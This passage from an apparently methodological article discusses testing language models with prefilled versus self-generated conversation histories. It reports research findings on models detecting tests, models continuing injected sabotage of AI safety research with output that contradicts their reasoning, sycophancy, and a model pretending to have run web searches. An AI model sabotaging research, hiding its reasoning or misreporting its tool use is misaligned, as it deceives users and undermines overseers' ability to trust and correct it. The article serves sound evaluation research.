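It is also unclear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews some studies in which awareness of a test shifted safety-related behavior, in directions that varied between models. In another study it reviews, researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. A high detection rate therefore means that a test's result may be distorted, but it does not show the size or direction of the distortion.

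### Self-recognition and newer models

Other studies suggest that *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, gives models some ability to recognize their own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can identify their own text, sometimes from only a sentence or two, while models without post-training cannot. Post-trained models are also less uncertain about the next word when they write as the assistant, which could serve as an internal signal that the text is their own.

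*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested a related ability in Llama 3.1 70B. The system message gave a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of the model's response. The model then answered a question and looked for signs of an insertion, such as an abrupt change of style. The study concludes that post-trained models recognize and react to their own output. However, like the detailed question in Wang and colleagues' experiments, this setup prompts the model to search for clues that it might otherwise ignore.

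*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026) reports less impressive results. It tested whether 25 models could tell if the previous message came from the assistant, the user or the system. Only seven met the passing threshold, which was to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for their own messages than for messages from the user or the system. This task differs from spotting an inserted assistant reply, but the result suggests that many models have only a weak sense of which messages are theirs.

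Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, urges similar caution about experiments in which researchers plant a concept in a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices it. He repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge. Style, success and formatting are such factors in Wang and colleagues' tests.

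The newest models in those tests, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, already have successors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6 and remarked on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Susceptibility is how easily inserted text steers a model, so it is closer to resistance than to detection. The two changes are consistent with the finding that a model can become more suspicious without becoming harder to steer.

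Testers can't repeat all of Wang and colleagues' experiments on recent Claude models, because these models no longer accept text that testers supply as the start of the current reply. Testers can still insert a complete earlier reply and ask the model about it. For a fair comparison, they would also need conversations that the model wrote itself. They would have to remove the hidden reasoning from both, because otherwise the model could recognize the inserted reply just by its missing reasoning.

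## When is a prefilled history the right choice, and how can a test use both kinds?

A tester who wants to know whether a model remembers a fact from turn 2 has to control what comes between that fact and the question. In a self-generated history, the model may have restated the fact in an earlier reply, as GPT-5.5 did with the user's cat, and could then answer from that reply instead of from turn 2. With a prefilled history, the tester can choose how far the question is from the fact and make sure that no reply repeats it, so the test measures only recall.

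A claim that a deployed model keeps to an instruction for 30 turns is a claim about J, so the model has to write all 30 replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in long conversations with a simulated user, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A tester could prefill the reply that sets the limit, but would then not learn how often the model sets one, or how firmly.

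### Situations a model seldom reaches

Some failures are too rare for a tester to wait for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which four Claude models worked as research agents inside imaginary AI companies. Across 297 scenarios, the institute found no case of a model starting to sabotage the research unprompted. Even if these were 297 independent runs, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and the tester would still not know what a model does once sabotage is under way.

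The institute therefore had a separate model write histories in which the assistant had begun to sabotage the research. It cut these off at various points and had the tested models continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included open reasoning about it, its visible output did not match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

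The 7% is an average of V(*h*) over histories that Mythos Preview may never produce, so it doesn't measure how often the model commits sabotage in actual use. The UK AI Security Institute considers this evidence less direct than the unprompted test. The evidence applies most directly when several models share a task and one inherits another's work. Opus 4.7's clean record is also hard to interpret, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects its history was inserted.

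### Conversations that have already gone wrong

Developers use the same method to test recovery. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes two tests about suicide and self-harm. In the multi-turn test, the model writes all its own replies, while in the other it continues a real conversation between a user and an older Claude model, which had sometimes handled the subject badly. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

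| History | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86 | 78 | 56 |
| An older Claude model's | 91 | 73 | 36 |

Anthropic calls the second test harder, yet Opus 4.5 scored higher on it. The order of the models is the same in both rows, but Opus 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1 grows from 30 points to 55. The tests use different conversations, so we can't attribute the change to the type of history alone.

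A similar pair of tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When another Claude model played the user over dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when these models took over older conversations, they corrected course in only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases, respectively. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive.

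These low rates are hard to judge because nobody had selected the older conversations for bad replies, so the earlier model may have made no mistake to correct in some of them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) avoids this problem by using only conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were significantly less sycophantic than earlier models in this test.

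The test doesn't show how often the new models would get into such conversations by themselves. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of a large sample of real guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships, but these figures are for the models people were using at the time.

Suppose one model becomes sycophantic in 2% of its conversations and recovers in 40% of those, while another becomes sycophantic in 10% and recovers in 70%. The second does better in a recovery test, but it leaves 3% of its users with bad advice, compared with 1.2% for the first.

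### Forecasts from ordinary conversations

OpenAI draws its histories from ordinary use instead of selecting bad ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with a released model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The work follows a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll on "production evaluations".

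A grading model checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as fabricating facts. The study used the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

For disallowed content, such as hate speech, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast rate.

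Williams and colleagues then tested whether the older model's replies had caused such errors. After GPT-5.4's release, they had it continue conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. The difference between GPT-5.4's rates on the two sets measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's histories. The difference between GPT-5.4's rate on its own histories and its rate in deployment measures how much the test software differs from the live service.

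The largest errors came from the test software. If it had matched the live service perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Borrowed histories therefore caused smaller errors than the test software did for two successive models from one developer. That may not hold for models that are less alike. The two sets of conversations also differ in date and in what users asked, so the factor of 2.5 isn't due to the assistant's replies alone.

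Real histories also make a test harder to recognize. A separate GPT-5.2 call classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of traditional tests. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 had continued histories from its own deployment, so the figures don't show whether another model's replies in the history would make a model suspect a test.

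Outside researchers have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore used WildChat, a public dataset of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast misbehavior in recent OpenAI models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and errors were about 37 times as large for misbehavior connected with agents as for other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so WildChat as a whole provides little evidence about long dialogue.

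Sheahan and Carroll also compared their rankings with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one model play the user in a long conversation with another. Eleven models had scores from both methods, which ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. That is encouraging for tests with prefilled histories, but it may only reflect newer models doing better on both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely track general quality, and they warn that their OpenAI judge may have favored OpenAI models.

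### One graded reply about health

OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark scores the final turn of medical conversations. Experts wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria for its 5,000 conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.1%, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% and Fable 5 scored 61.2%. A penalty for long answers lowered Fable 5.1's score to 60%.

With prefilled histories, every model answers the same patients, which allows a controlled comparison of how well the models use the information they have, but not of how well they obtain it. Suppose a patient with a headache mentions a blood thinner at turn 3 because the assistant asked about medication. Every tested model then receives this fact, including one that would never have asked. Anthropic averaged five trials, but repeating trials on fixed histories can't show which models would have asked.

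Anthropic's multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm includes the model's earlier decisions. Experts describe the user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model responds appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed 60% of the time (±14 points, about the margin that 50 independent conversations would give). With the system message from Anthropic's consumer product, it passed 94% of the time. The gap between prefilled and self-generated histories may therefore be quite different in the product than in a test without that system message.

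### Three histories for one model

A tester who can afford more than one kind of history can measure the gaps directly. The user's messages must be scripted and must make sense after any reply, as in the Lisbon example. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model through each scenario several times and save every conversation.
2. Have it write the last reply again from each saved history. These scores estimate J and show how much regeneration alone changes them.
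3. Replace the earlier replies with gold ones and score a new last reply.
4. Replace them with a neutral word and score again.

The tester should treat hidden reasoning the same way in all three kinds of history.

Suppose a model scores 78% with its own histories, 92% with gold ones and 84% with blanks. In the earlier notation, *p* · *d* is the average cost of the model's mistakes, *b* is the extra benefit of gold replies, and *g* is the benefit of its own error-free replies over blanks. The gaps give

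*p* · *d* + *b* = 14 and *p* · *d* − *g* = 6.

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. If *b* and *g* are not negative, mistakes could lower the score by anywhere from 6 to 14 points. A fourth score, the average over the model's own histories that contain no mistakes, determines all three. If that average is 90%, the model's own good replies add 6 points compared with blanks, gold replies add another 2, and mistakes lower the score by 12. The tester should compare clean and faulty histories within each scenario, because mistakes are more common in hard scenarios.

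As another control, Chen and colleagues took TurnFlow scenarios that a model consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into one message. Models passed a substantial share of these versions, so the task itself had not been too hard. The same change had little effect on scenarios that the models had consistently passed.

The saved conversations are a good source of prefilled histories because they contain the model's own style and mistakes. Reusing them also lets the tester study rare mistakes without generating many more full conversations. If a model slips into euros in 4% of 500 conversations, the tester has 20 faulty histories and can collect ten last replies from each. Weighting the Lisbon example's pass rates (50% after a slip and 90% otherwise) by how often each case occurs gives an overall score of 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 90 = 88.4%. Williams and colleagues propose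 similar weighting for rare failures, in which the tester deliberately samples more of the risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling.

This works only for mistakes the model makes at least occasionally, so it could not have replaced the institute's invented sabotage. The histories also become off-policy once the developer updates the model.

### Exchanging histories between models

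To compare models, a tester can give each model's histories to all the others. The table below shows invented scores as percentages, with a row for each model that wrote the history and a column for each model that wrote the last reply.

| Source of the history | A answers | B answers | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 66 | 58 |
| Column average | 60 | 73 | |

When each model continues its own histories, A beats B by 70 to 66. But B is better at continuing a given history, beating A by 10 points when both continue A's histories and by 16 when both continue B's. A leads in the ordinary test because it writes more helpful histories, which raise A's score by 20 points and B's by 14 compared with B's histories.

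Scores average 17 points higher with A's histories than with B's (75 − 58) and 13 points higher with B's last replies than with A's (73 − 60), which accounts exactly for A's 4-point lead. A company choosing one model for whole conversations should pick A, while a company that needs a model to take over A's existing conversations should pick B.

The table also gives a rough measure of whether models do better with their own histories. Scores average 68 on own histories and 65 on exchanged ones. With only two models, this 3-point difference could equally mean that B copes better with poor histories. Testing more models, as Khraishi and colleagues did with nine, would help to separate these explanations.

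The score should cover only the last reply, as in Khraishi and colleagues' CoQA test. The user's messages should also be the same in every history, because those messages alone often changed the verdict in TurnFlow's exchange.

If five models each write a six-turn conversation, the conversations take 30 requests per scenario. Exchanging the histories adds only 20 more, one for each pairing of a model with another model's history. If running every pairing is still too expensive, a tester can use histories from three or four dissimilar source models and report the scores for each source. A ranking that changes with the source is not reliable enough to publish as a single list.

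### What a paper should report

- *Who wrote each turn.* This includes any human edits and any model that stepped in. In Anthropic's HealthBench runs, Claude Opus 5 answered whenever a safety filter blocked Fable 5.1, so a reader needs to know how often that happened.
- *The source model, its version and the date of the histories.* The version of the benchmark matters too. Chen and colleagues replaced some of TurnFlow's scenarios for its public release but kept the total at 490, so the number of scenarios does not identify the version.
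- *The number of conversation paths per scenario, and separately the number of last replies per path.* Anthropic's test of influence operations, for instance, generates ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios. Ten replies to one saved conversation would be a much weaker sample.
- *The treatment of hidden reasoning.* A paper should state whether the histories contained it, who wrote it, and whether the service dropped any of it. The system message belongs here as well, since it is also part of the input that a visible transcript omits.
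- *Formatting checks.* Testers should save the exact request sent to the model and search it for stray tags like those that Wang and colleagues found. They can also reload a model's own conversation through the test software and compare the new request with the original. Any difference in the text comes from the software.
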